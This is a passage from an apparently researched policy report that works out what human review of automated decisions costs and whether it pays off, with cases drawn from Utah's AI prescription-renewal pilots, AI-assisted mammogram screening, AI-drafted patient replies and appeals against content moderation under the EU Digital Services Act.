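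On these figures, checking every recommended renewal once, and 9% of them twice, costs an estimated $14.63 per renewal. Neither physician approved the renewal in 3% of cases, so Doctronic spends about $490 on physicians for each one stopped. Under the break-even rule, the review is worth its cost only if stopping one of those renewals prevents more than $490 of harm on average.

That is doubtful for an allergy tablet. The pilot had no reported serious incidents in its first three months, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But Doctronic's list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner. If one in a hundred of the questionable renewals led to a $50,000 hospital stay (invented figures), the average harm per questionable renewal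 would be $500, and reviewing every renewal would just pay for itself.

Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to state data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). This completion rate of about a quarter is far below the 72% approval rate, probably because many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation. So there is little evidence yet on how well the system works without a doctor.

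### Who pays and answers for the Utah physicians

In both pilots, the company pays the physicians and can recover the cost only from its patients or investors. Utah pays for its own supervision. A $4 renewal saves $35 for a patient who would otherwise pay $39 for a video visit, but the price may be that low only because investors expect the reviews to stop.

Doctronic's contract leaves patients free to sue if a renewal injures them. The state's licensing division promises not to discipline a physician simply for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. That promise protects the physician's licence but doesn't determine who would owe the patient damages. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, TechTarget reports.

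Nolla's later contract is clearer. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This gives Nolla a financial reason to keep checking, which matters more as the required checks become rarer.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but lawyers still question whether such systems count as medical devices that need the agency's permission.

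### Mammograms: one radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need two readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to the usual double reading or to a group in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

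A radiologist therefore still saw every mammogram. Lång and colleagues published the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and the two-year follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
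| Healthy women recalled for tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers, are the usual measure of what screening missed, though some of them weren't yet visible on the mammogram. The AI group's slightly lower count, 82 compared with 93, could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse, and the researchers had set the limit at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The result was within that limit, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one.

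The increase of 76 in cancers found is much clearer. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent within two years. Some women will have gained from earlier treatment, and others may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

### What a saved reading is worth

The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. The value of those readings depends on whether you use the price a buyer pays for a reading or the cost of a radiologist's time.

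Medicare pays American radiologists roughly $35 to interpret a screening mammogram. At that price, the saved readings are worth $1.7 million, or $32 per woman. But the fee also covers the radiologist's report, office costs and malpractice insurance, and American screening normally uses a single reader. A Swedish radiologist reading in batches is far quicker, and Lång's team assumed 50 mammograms an hour in an earlier analysis of the trial. At that speed, the saved readings would take 969 hours, worth $156,000 at $161 an hour, or $2.94 per woman.

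| Value of a reading | Readings saved | Total saved | Saved per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 (approximate Medicare fee) | 48,444 | $1.7 million | $32 |
| $3.22 (calculated from time and wage) | 48,444 | $156,000 | $2.94 |

The lower figure is closer to what a Swedish region would save in staff time, though it uses an American wage. It would cover only a low price for the software. If the AI cost $5 per mammogram (an invented price), the region would lose $2.06 per woman, or about $109,000 in all. That is around $1,400 for each of the 76 extra cancers found, before the cost of tests and treatment. A health service might well accept that for better screening, but it would not save money. A region that can't hire enough radiologists has a further reason to want the 969 hours, whatever they cost.

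Swedish women pay nothing for screening, so taxpayers bear the cost or keep the saving. In the United States some patients pay for the AI themselves. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has charged $40 for an optional AI analysis, which is more than Medicare's fee for the radiologist and generally isn't covered by insurance. The AI in Sweden replaces a second reader, but RadNet's is used in addition to the usual one, so no saving on readings offsets its price.

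Selling AI to patients also makes it harder to tell how well it works. In RadNet's analysis of about 747,000 women, presented in 2024, 36% chose to pay for AI. Radiologists found cancer 43% more often in those women than in the others, but the researchers attributed about half of the difference to higher-risk women being more willing to pay.

### Replies that AI drafts and a clinician sends

Many American hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors about test results, side effects and refills. A clinician can send, edit or discard each draft. Early studies found that the drafts saved clinicians little or no time.

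At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave 162 clinicians AI-drafted replies to patient messages for five weeks. The clinicians used the drafts for 20% of replies on average and spent no less time replying, though they reported feeling less burdened and exhausted. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with drafts spent 21.8% more time reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, while their reply time didn't change significantly. Clinicians with drafts have to read both the patient's message and the AI's reply, even if newer models write drafts that need fewer changes.

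Clinicians who read AI drafts quickly may miss most of the errors in them. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained a planted error. The physicians missed an average of 2.67 of the four errors, and only one physician addressed them all. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting, or more careful because they knew they were in a study.

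Even this weak review can be worth its price. In Chen and colleagues (2024), cancer doctors judged that 7.7% of GPT-4's draft replies to simulated patients could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited. If reviewers catch a third of such drafts, as they did with the planted errors, they stop 2.6 dangerous replies in every hundred and let through 5.1. If reading a draft takes one minute, at $2.68, the review costs about $105 per dangerous reply stopped, much less than a serious injury would. This estimate is rough, because the two studies tested different kinds of error and current models probably make fewer.

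### Unpaid review and signed liability

Clinicians usually get no separate payment for checking a draft. Medicare pays for some online exchanges, but only if the clinician spends at least five minutes on them over seven days, and the lowest fee is roughly $15. A four-minute reply costs $10.73 in a physician's time but is too short on its own to qualify for a fee.

Under this rule, saving time can even lose the clinic money. If a draft cuts a reply from six minutes to four, the clinic saves $5.37 of the physician's time but loses the $15 fee, and the patient no longer has to pay her share of it. More often, the clinician answers messages in the evening without extra pay, so the work takes up her own time, and she can shorten it by reading less carefully.

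A clinician who sends a software-drafted reply usually also bears the legal risk. Under ordinary American malpractice law, she is responsible for its contents much as if she had written it, and a hospital may be liable for the staff it employs. A patient could sue the software's maker too, but the maker can point out that a professional approved the text. Courts have decided few such cases, so it is still uncertain how they would divide liability.

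California's AB 3030 shows how approval can shift responsibility. Since January 2025, the law has required clinics to tell patients when AI generated a message about their health and how to reach a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is sensible if the clinician examines the message, but a clinic can also avoid the notice by having someone approve it unexamined, which gives the patient less reason to question a wrong answer.

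Disagreeing with the AI also carries legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to recall patients whenever the software suggests it, even if she sees nothing wrong. The hospital then pays for extra tests, and the override rate falls without any improvement in the software.

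### Does every decision need a clinician?

Utah's Medical Licensing Board thinks prescription renewals need human review, at least for now. In an April 2026 letter, it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board learned of the pilot only after it had started. State officials kept the pilot going and later set up a joint working group with the board.

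The consumer group Public Citizen makes the main medical argument for human review in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Even a renewal that looks like paperwork may be when someone notices that the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. Doctronic's AI asks about all of these, which weakens the argument. However, a patient who doesn't know that her kidneys are failing can't report it in a questionnaire, and a doctor who reads only the AI's summary wouldn't know either. The argument therefore supports a review with access to the patient's records and test results, which takes longer than five minutes, but gives little support to a quick approval.

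However, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. A count of the AI's mistakes leaves out the harm to patients who run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a renewal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello wrote that the pilot deserves analysis and "not dismissal out of hand", but also criticised the lack of a planned independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review.

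There is better evidence in breast screening that AI can do some of the work alone. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Among the women who turned out to have cancer, the AI flagged 246 and the two radiologists together flagged 250. Radiologists still discussed every flagged mammogram before recalling anyone, so the study supports removing people from the first reading but not from the decision to recall. Removing the remaining radiologist from the first reading would save a further $3.22 to $35 per woman at the prices given earlier.

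Clinicians may also become less useful as reviewers over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors in Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it once they had grown used to it. The study wasn't randomised, and the doctors' workload may have changed too. If the effect is real, hospitals that want competent reviewers will have to pay for regular practice without AI as well as for the review.

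The case for ending universal review is strongest when independent evidence shows that the AI does as well alone, a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, and the company pays for any harm. Nolla's acne creams nearly meet the last two conditions, but the evidence so far comes from Nolla itself. Renewing a blood thinner meets none of the conditions yet. Utah could let physicians check only a sample of allergy tablet renewals while they kept checking every blood thinner renewal, at $13.42 each. If Doctronic couldn't pay for that out of its $4 fee, it could charge more for blood thinner renewals. Adding the full cost of the check would bring the price to $17.42, which is still less than half the price of its video visit.

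## Content moderation: what an independent human decision costs

A content moderator's time costs a small fraction of a doctor's, and a first review of a removed post usually costs cents. But an independent second review can cost the platform €100 to €1,500.

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia asked a dispute body to review Facebook's removal of a nude picture. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, require. The dispute body sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

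### Three decisions about one post

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a user contest the removal of a post twice. If software removes a photographer's picture, the platform must give its reasons and tell the photographer how to appeal, but no person has to look at the picture first.

The photographer can then complain to the platform free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. Article 20 of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise the platform's answer, which may not rest solely on automated means, but it doesn't clearly require a person to examine every complaint. A platform might argue that it complies if software drafts the answers and an employee approves them in batches, which would be close to rubber-stamping.

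Under Article 21, the photographer can also go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech regulator CTU. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays a reasonable fee that may not exceed the body's costs, and it can't recover the money from the user even if it wins, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

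People who report someone else's post have the same rights if the platform leaves it up. The Act's one broad waiver covers both kinds of appeal and exempts most platforms run by companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover.

### What a moderator's minute costs

Platforms rarely publish what they pay moderators or how many posts each must clear in an hour. Germany's 2026 minimum wage of €13.90 an hour sets a lower limit for moderators there, or €19.46 as a loaded wage (1.4 times pay). Perrigo's *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (TIME, 2022) reported that some moderators at an outsourcing centre in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour, or $2.10 loaded. The contractor, Sama, has since stopped moderating content, so the figure is only a rough guide to pay today.

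The hourly quotas in the table are assumptions, and the costs are calculated from them.

| Posts per hour | Time per post | Cost in Germany | Cost in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 seconds | €0.16 | $0.02 |
| 60 | 1 minute | €0.32 | $0.04 |
| 12 | 5 minutes | €1.62 | $0.18 |

The costs are higher in practice, because platforms also pay for training, psychological support, supervisors and the contractor's profit. A moderator who doesn't speak the language of the post may need more than a minute, or make the wrong decision.

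Platforms have been cutting moderators even at these prices. In August 2025 TikTok told several hundred people in Britain that their jobs were at risk. It said it was concentrating moderation in fewer places and using better technology, and that software already made more than 85% of its removals. In Berlin about 150 moderators faced dismissal, and the union ver.di accused TikTok of replacing them with AI and contractors. At the minimum wage and 1,600 hours a year, 150 moderators would cost about €4.7 million a year and could look at 14.4 million posts in that time, spending a minute on each.

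TikTok (2025) reported, as EU rules require, that it removed about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025, and gave its accuracy as 99.2%. If that rate applies to removals, about 222,000 of them were mistakes. Giving every removed item one minute of a German moderator's time would have cost €9.0 million, or €41 per mistake if the moderators caught them all. TikTok measured the accuracy itself, and a higher error rate would lower the cost per mistake caught.

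Smaller publishers sometimes argue that they can't afford to give each case much attention. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard told the media regulator KommAustria that it handled 40,000 to 50,000 reader comments a day and that, with its budget and staff, it couldn't reasonably explain individual removals in more detail. KommAustria opened proceedings against the publisher in April 2024.

The newspaper needs to give an explanation only to people whose comments it restricts, so the burden is smaller than the number of comments suggests. If it removed 2% of 45,000 daily comments (an invented share) and spent two minutes explaining each removal, it would need 30 hours of work a day. At the German minimum wage, that would cost €584 a day, compared with €14,595 for a one-minute look at every comment. The explanations would still cost over €200,000 a year, a serious expense for a newspaper's comment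 section.

### 165 million complaints to the platforms

Platforms decide most appeals themselves. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases in the same period, about one for every 92,000 internal complaints.

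If moderators in Germany had spent two minutes on each complaint, the work would have cost about €107 million, or €2.16 for each decision reversed. At the Nairobi wage, it would have cost $11.6 million. These sums probably overstate what the platforms spent, since software may have prepared many of the answers.

As with other appeals, users choose which decisions to challenge, so the 30% doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. It is also a poor measure of the mistakes that remain after a complaint, which an outside body is meant to catch.

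### From €51.69 to €1,500 for an outside decision

The prices in the table come from the bodies' own fee rules. The prices for Appeals Centre Europe are those in force when it opened in November 2024.

| Body | What the platform pays | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| ADR Center, Italy | €250 if the case settles before a decision; €500 for a basic decision; up to €1,500 for a complex one | Nothing |
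| Appeals Centre Europe, Ireland (at launch) | €95, plus €5 if the user won | €5, refunded if the user won |
| RTR, Austria | €51.69 to €465.21, depending on how fast the platform replies | Nothing, or €51.69 for a complaint clearly made in bad faith |

ADR Center's *Service Fees* defines a basic case as one that involves one user, one piece of content and no new legal issue, and takes an evaluator at most two hours. A complex case may involve several posts, technical evidence, a risk to children or a disputed point of law. It costs €500 plus €250 for each hour beyond the first two, so a four-hour case costs €1,000. The platform pays nothing for complaints that ADR Center rejects as inadmissible.

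Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* set the same €95 fee for platforms whether a case was routine or needed a specialist. The centre planned to review the fee every quarter, so it may have changed. The centre has dropped its €5 fee for users. User Rights, a Berlin body, is also free to users and bills platforms under its own schedule of costs. *First national dispute settlement body for online platforms established* (Etteldorf, 2024) describes its certification.

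ADR Center's basic fee is about five times Appeals Centre Europe's launch fee of €95, and close to the £680 that British financial firms pay their ombudsman. The gap is partly explained by the work. ADR Center handles illegal content, including privacy violations and intellectual property, which may need a lawyer, while Appeals Centre Europe checks only whether the platform followed its own rules. Full-time reviewers can apply those rules to many similar posts. ADR Center sends each case to an evaluator whose time it prices at €250 an hour, so €95 would cover only 23 minutes.

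Fees also depend on the volume of cases. ADR Center based its fees on its first 350 or so cases. Appeals Centre Europe received about 12,400 eligible disputes in the year to March 2026, over which it can spread the cost of managers, software and legal advice. It also started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, an appeals panel for Meta's hardest moderation cases. The grant may have made a low opening price easier to sustain, though the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was satisfied that the centre could support itself on its fees. The regulator's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) found that those fees did not exceed the centre's estimated costs.

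The reviewer's wage isn't the main part of either price. If a reviewer earns €25 an hour (an invented figure), two hours of work cost €70 once employer costs are added. The body must also request the post, follow up with the platform, translate, and explain its decision in writing. It also screens many complaints for which it can't charge. User Rights found 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, so each case it could decide had to cover the cost of rejecting about one other.

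Austria's public media regulator, RTR, charges platforms according to how quickly and fully they reply. Under the schedule that RTR (2026) has applied since April, a platform pays €51.69 for a full reply within 14 days, €103.38 within 28 days, €310.14 within 45 days and €465.21 after that. A reply that barely addresses the case costs another €310.14, though RTR can waive this if the platform corrects the reply in time. Missing the deadline costs a further €310.14. The fees only contribute to RTR's costs. RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025 außergerichtliche Streitbeilegungsstelle* records 1,004 applications in twelve months. Even if all of them had been admissible, the lowest fee would have raised only about €52,000. Taxpayers or other funds presumably cover much of the rest.

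### Why 88% of decisions for users doesn't mean 88% errors

Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

- In 7,378 cases the platform didn't provide the content, and the centre made a "default decision" for the user.
- In 1,714 cases it examined the content and disagreed with the platform.
- In 1,193 cases it examined the content and agreed with the platform.

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which someone saw the content. Users win default decisions because the platform failed to cooperate, so these decisions don't show whether the platform was right to remove the post.

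Appeals Centre Europe began making default decisions because some platforms weren't sharing content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Early coverage tended to mix these with decisions based on a review of the content. For example, Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* introduced the first report by noting that the centre had overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions it ruled on, though it did mention that some were overturned for procedural reasons.

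Even the 59% is a poor guide to posts like the photographer's, because about half of the cases the centre examined concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up. Campaign groups sent in many of them. The override rate was 52% for removed posts and about 35% for suspended accounts, of which there were fewer than 150 cases.

The centre overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it examined, or 49%, but these were all disputes that someone thought worth pursuing. The rate is therefore compatible with TikTok's claim of 99.2% accuracy. If TikTok wrongly removed 222,000 items in six months, a dispute body could easily receive 41 of them in a year.

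User Rights reported a higher rate for 2025. According to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those it gave a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in outside review.

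Missing information pushed up the User Rights figure too. In disputes over restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to supply, User Rights decided 66% without the information it needed, nearly always in the user's favor. As a simplified example, if users won 44% of cases automatically and 72.1% of the others on the merits, they would win 84.4% overall. The actual calculation is more complicated because platforms reversed their own decisions early in 35.8% of completed cases.

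Default decisions also raise the cost of each actual review. If platforms paid Appeals Centre Europe's launch fee of €95 for all 10,285 decisions, they would owe €977,075, or €336 for each of the 2,907 cases in which someone examined the content. About €701,000 of the total would be for the 7,378 decisions made without a review.

### Is an outside review worth €95?

The next table compares the cost of finding one mistake at each stage. The last row applies Appeals Centre Europe's override rate to ADR Center's price for illustration. All the results are calculations that assume the reviewer is right.

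| Review | Cost per review | Share of decisions found wrong | Cost per mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute check of every TikTok removal | €0.32 | 0.8% | €41 |
| Two-minute internal complaint | €0.65 | 30% | €2.16 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed posts it examined | €95 | 52% | €183 |
| ADR Center, basic case | €500 | 52% (assumed) | €962 |

Under the break-even rule, a €95 outside review is worth its cost only if a wrongful removal does more than €183 of harm. Removing a holiday photo seems unlikely to do that much, though a photographer may lose work if clients can't see a portfolio. For someone who earns a living from an account, €183 is a low threshold. At the 35% override rate for suspensions, a wrongful ban would need to do only €271 of harm to justify the fee.

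Outside review makes most sense for suspended accounts, where platforms cooperate least. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of them. The other users waited for a decision in their favour that was made without any evidence about their account, and Meta could ignore it.

The average wait for a decision was 65 days. A suspended user may lose income every day of the wait, but the platform pays nothing extra for a longer one unless the body charges for delay, as RTR does.

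### How platforms refuse

*Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the ODS Network, the association of certified dispute bodies, sets out the reasons platforms give for not taking part. The bodies wrote it to persuade regulators, but it reproduces several of the platforms' replies.

Platforms' most important claim in practice is that they acted on a user's *behaviour*, not on anything the user posted. The Act covers decisions about information that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The bodies accept that this excludes suspensions for, say, spreading malware or logging in from a blocked device, but they say platforms have used the argument to keep out thousands of other cases. For example, a platform that suspends someone after five offending posts may call the pattern "behaviour", even though each strike was a decision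 about a post. The bodies' argument is stronger, because otherwise a user could contest the removal of one post but not a ban that followed from five.

Platforms also argue that there's no dispute left once a restriction has expired. The bodies describe a post about a candidate in an election on 1 December. The platform removed it on 26 November, restored it on 3 December, and then refused to engage because the restriction was over. A ruling could still remove a strike from the user's record, even though it would come too late for the election. And if expired restrictions were exempt, a platform could avoid review by keeping restrictions short. Platforms make a similar argument about Instagram stories, which disappear after a day. The economic case for refusing is stronger there, because a €95 ruling on a vanished story may benefit nobody, but the Act contains no such exception.

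Some platforms also refuse cases by saying that their records place the user outside Europe. The bodies want evidence about the particular user instead of a template answer, because without it they can't tell whether the objection is valid. Some platforms say that the original report of a bad post was too vague. The bodies don't accept this if the user credibly claims to have given the details the Act requires. YouTube maintains that comments under its videos fall outside the Act. The bodies reject this outright, because nothing in the Act exempts single features of a platform.

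Privacy is a more serious reason for a platform to hesitate, because a dispute body may need to see a private post, the thread around it and the user's history of strikes. In October 2025 a YouTube spokesperson said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data with it, according to an AFP story carried by Black Belt News Network. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre and sent it content for the first time. This suggests the problem could be solved, although the dispute bodies say a platform may not make such an agreement a condition of cooperating.

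Some failures are probably technical. Eder and colleagues note that platforms with separate internal systems can struggle to trace a decision from start to finish. RTR reported that a complicated registration process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. In February 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission to look at improving platform disputes at industry's request* that dispute bodies had complained of slow replies and missing contact points in an early meeting with the European Commission. More than a year later, the bodies were still asking for basic contact addresses, although very large companies could afford to fix most of these problems.

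### Excessive fees and mass complaints

Technology companies mainly object that someone else decides how many cases they pay for. In *Implementation of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2024), CCIA Europe, the European arm of a technology trade association, warned that dispute settlement bodies might charge excessive fees and that users might send the same complaint to several of them. The association asked for a maximum cost per case, free or cheap handling when a user hadn't first complained to the platform, and a small user fee, refunded if the complaint was legitimate.

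The request that users complain to the platform first is reasonable on cost grounds. Internal complaints cost the platform perhaps 65 cents each, and nearly a third succeed. A user who skips that stage may cause a €500 bill for a mistake that a moderator would have corrected in two minutes. Appeals Centre Europe encourages users to complain to the platform first but doesn't require it, because the Act doesn't.

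The bodies reply that regulators already check whether fees exceed costs, and that platforms shouldn't be able to dispute this again in every case. They also say they see no worrying pattern of abuse in their data, and that a large number of complaints from one person or group isn't abusive in itself.

One mass submission supports the industry's complaint. In March 2026 the non-profit organisation Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre sided with Vigilia Tech in all 20 cases it had examined by the time of its report. If there were 300 disputes, they would cost Meta €28,500 at the launch fee, or €150,000 at ADR Center's basic fee. Those are large sums for checking comments that are mostly alike. A lower fee for groups of similar cases would answer part of the complaint without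 preventing anyone from bringing a dispute.

A €5 user fee might discourage careless complaints, but it would also put off people with valid ones, especially if they doubt that the platform will follow the decision.

The bodies also have a conflict of interest, which neither side discusses much. Users choose the body, and the body earns a fee for each eligible case, so one that often sided with platforms might lose business to one that didn't. The Act requires bodies to pay their reviewers without regard to the outcome, and Coimisiún na Meán found that pay at Appeals Centre Europe didn't depend on the number of disputes either. These safeguards protect the impartiality of individual reviewers better than that of the organisation, whose income still grows with the caseload, although the cap on fees limits how much it can gain.

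### When the platform ignores the decision

Platforms often don't do what the outside body recommends. In 64.9% of User Rights cases, the platform ended up handling the content as recommended, and that figure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta.

Users got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. If each case cost €95, which is Appeals Centre Europe's price and used here only as an illustration, TikTok would pay about €138 for every complaint that ended as the user wished, and Meta more than €1,350. A platform that ignores decisions pays just as much for the reviews and gets almost none of the benefit.

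Appeals Centre Europe has had similar trouble. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three groups that campaign against hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding decisions still matter because they reveal patterns. He has a point about hate speech in smaller languages. The centre disagreed with platforms in 84% of the cases it examined from digiQ, a Slovak group. A platform that chose to study those cases could find out what its software misses in Slovak, and would then get far more from the fee than one corrected post.

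The dispute bodies want regulators to say that platforms should normally follow a well-reasoned decision and explain any refusal. This would bring the system closer to binding rulings, which the Act deliberately avoided. A duty to give case-specific reasons would be easier to defend. Giving them would take an employee perhaps ten minutes, or €3.24 at the German minimum wage, and would at least show that someone had read the decision.

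### What a fee per case encourages

Disputes are currently so rare that the fee a platform pays for each one hardly affects its choices. In theory, having to pay for every dispute should lead a platform to make fewer mistakes. Gradoni and Ortolani, in *Vying for the Scales*, suggest that platforms should also want to cooperate, since they have to pay anyway.

If a platform spent one more minute of a moderator's time on each internal complaint, at 32 cents, the extra minute would pay for itself by preventing one €95 dispute per 293 complaints, or one €500 dispute per 1,542. On Pingen's figures, only about one complaint in 92,000 led to an outside review, so outside fees averaged about a tenth of a cent per complaint at €95 per dispute. Even if disputes were a hundred times as common, the extra minute would be worth its cost only at ADR Center's price, and only if it prevented most of them.

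A platform can reduce its bill more cheaply by not telling users about the dispute bodies. If 1% of the 165 million internal complaints had gone on to an outside body at €95 each, platforms would have paid about €157 million. The dispute bodies describe one platform that put the option behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but it hadn't answered a follow-up letter by the time of Appeals Centre Europe's 2026 report. A platform that advertises the option well pays more than one that doesn't, though this doesn't prove that platforms hide it to save money.

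The details of the fee can encourage better or worse conduct once a dispute has begun. ADR Center's half-price settlement saves a platform €250 if it admits a mistake early. The platform saves the same amount if it restores a post it was right to remove, which may be cheap for the platform and bad for whoever the post attacked. RTR's scale rewards fast replies rather than settlement. A platform that replies fully within two weeks pays €413.52 less than one that takes more than 45 days, whichever side wins.

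But a dispute body can't make refusal very expensive, because its fees may not exceed its costs, and a default decision takes less work than a review. Only regulators can impose a real penalty. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, including its duties to inform users and engage in good faith. A credible threat of such a fine would give a platform more reason to send the missing content than another €95 invoice would.

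## Whether reviewers catch errors, and whether checking fewer cases works

A reviewer may let a mistake through because she had too little time to examine the case, because she trusted the software over her own judgement, or because she suspected a mistake but had nothing to gain by pointing it out.

When a firm cuts costs, it directly causes a shortage of time for review. Cost-cutting is also partly responsible when reviewers gain nothing by disagreeing with the software, since rewarding careful work costs money, but managers may also discourage disagreement for reasons unrelated to the cost of review. People defer to software even when they aren't rushed, so paying for more review time won't by itself stop them deferring.

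Experiments that vary reviewers' time, workload or pay test the effects of cost pressure most directly. Few exist, and none of those described here reduced the time employees had to decide real cases.

### Too little time

Cigna's PxDx denials reportedly took an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is clearly too short to read a medical record. It is harder to say whether a reviewer with five minutes does worse than one with ten.

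Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on only about half of the 20 images. In each round, the experts had a time limit for half of the images. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong estimate.

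The study didn't find that the time limit made these switches more frequent, but with only about 39 switches in total, it could easily have missed a moderate increase. When the experts were short of time, they relied more on the AI, and when they switched to a wrong answer, that answer was further from the truth. But the AI improved their accuracy overall, so a hospital that hurries its pathologists may still do better with the software.

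Earlier research on the effect of time pressure is inconclusive. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when pressed for time and another in which they relied on it less.

A firm can also discourage corrections by making them more work than approvals. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

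Many review systems probably have the same imbalance. If a loan officer can approve a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the form encourages the officer to agree with the software. The lender could require a written reason either way. If each reason took three minutes to write, this would add $2.30 to the cost of each review at the average loaded wage of $45.95 an hour.

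More time may not help if the reviewer doesn't understand the rules. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Beck and colleagues paid participants, who had no special training, £1.95 for the ten checks, or about 20 pence each.

### Deference with enough time

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Those who worked in personnel chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to, from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers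 paid each professional according to how well one of the applicants they had chosen had done.

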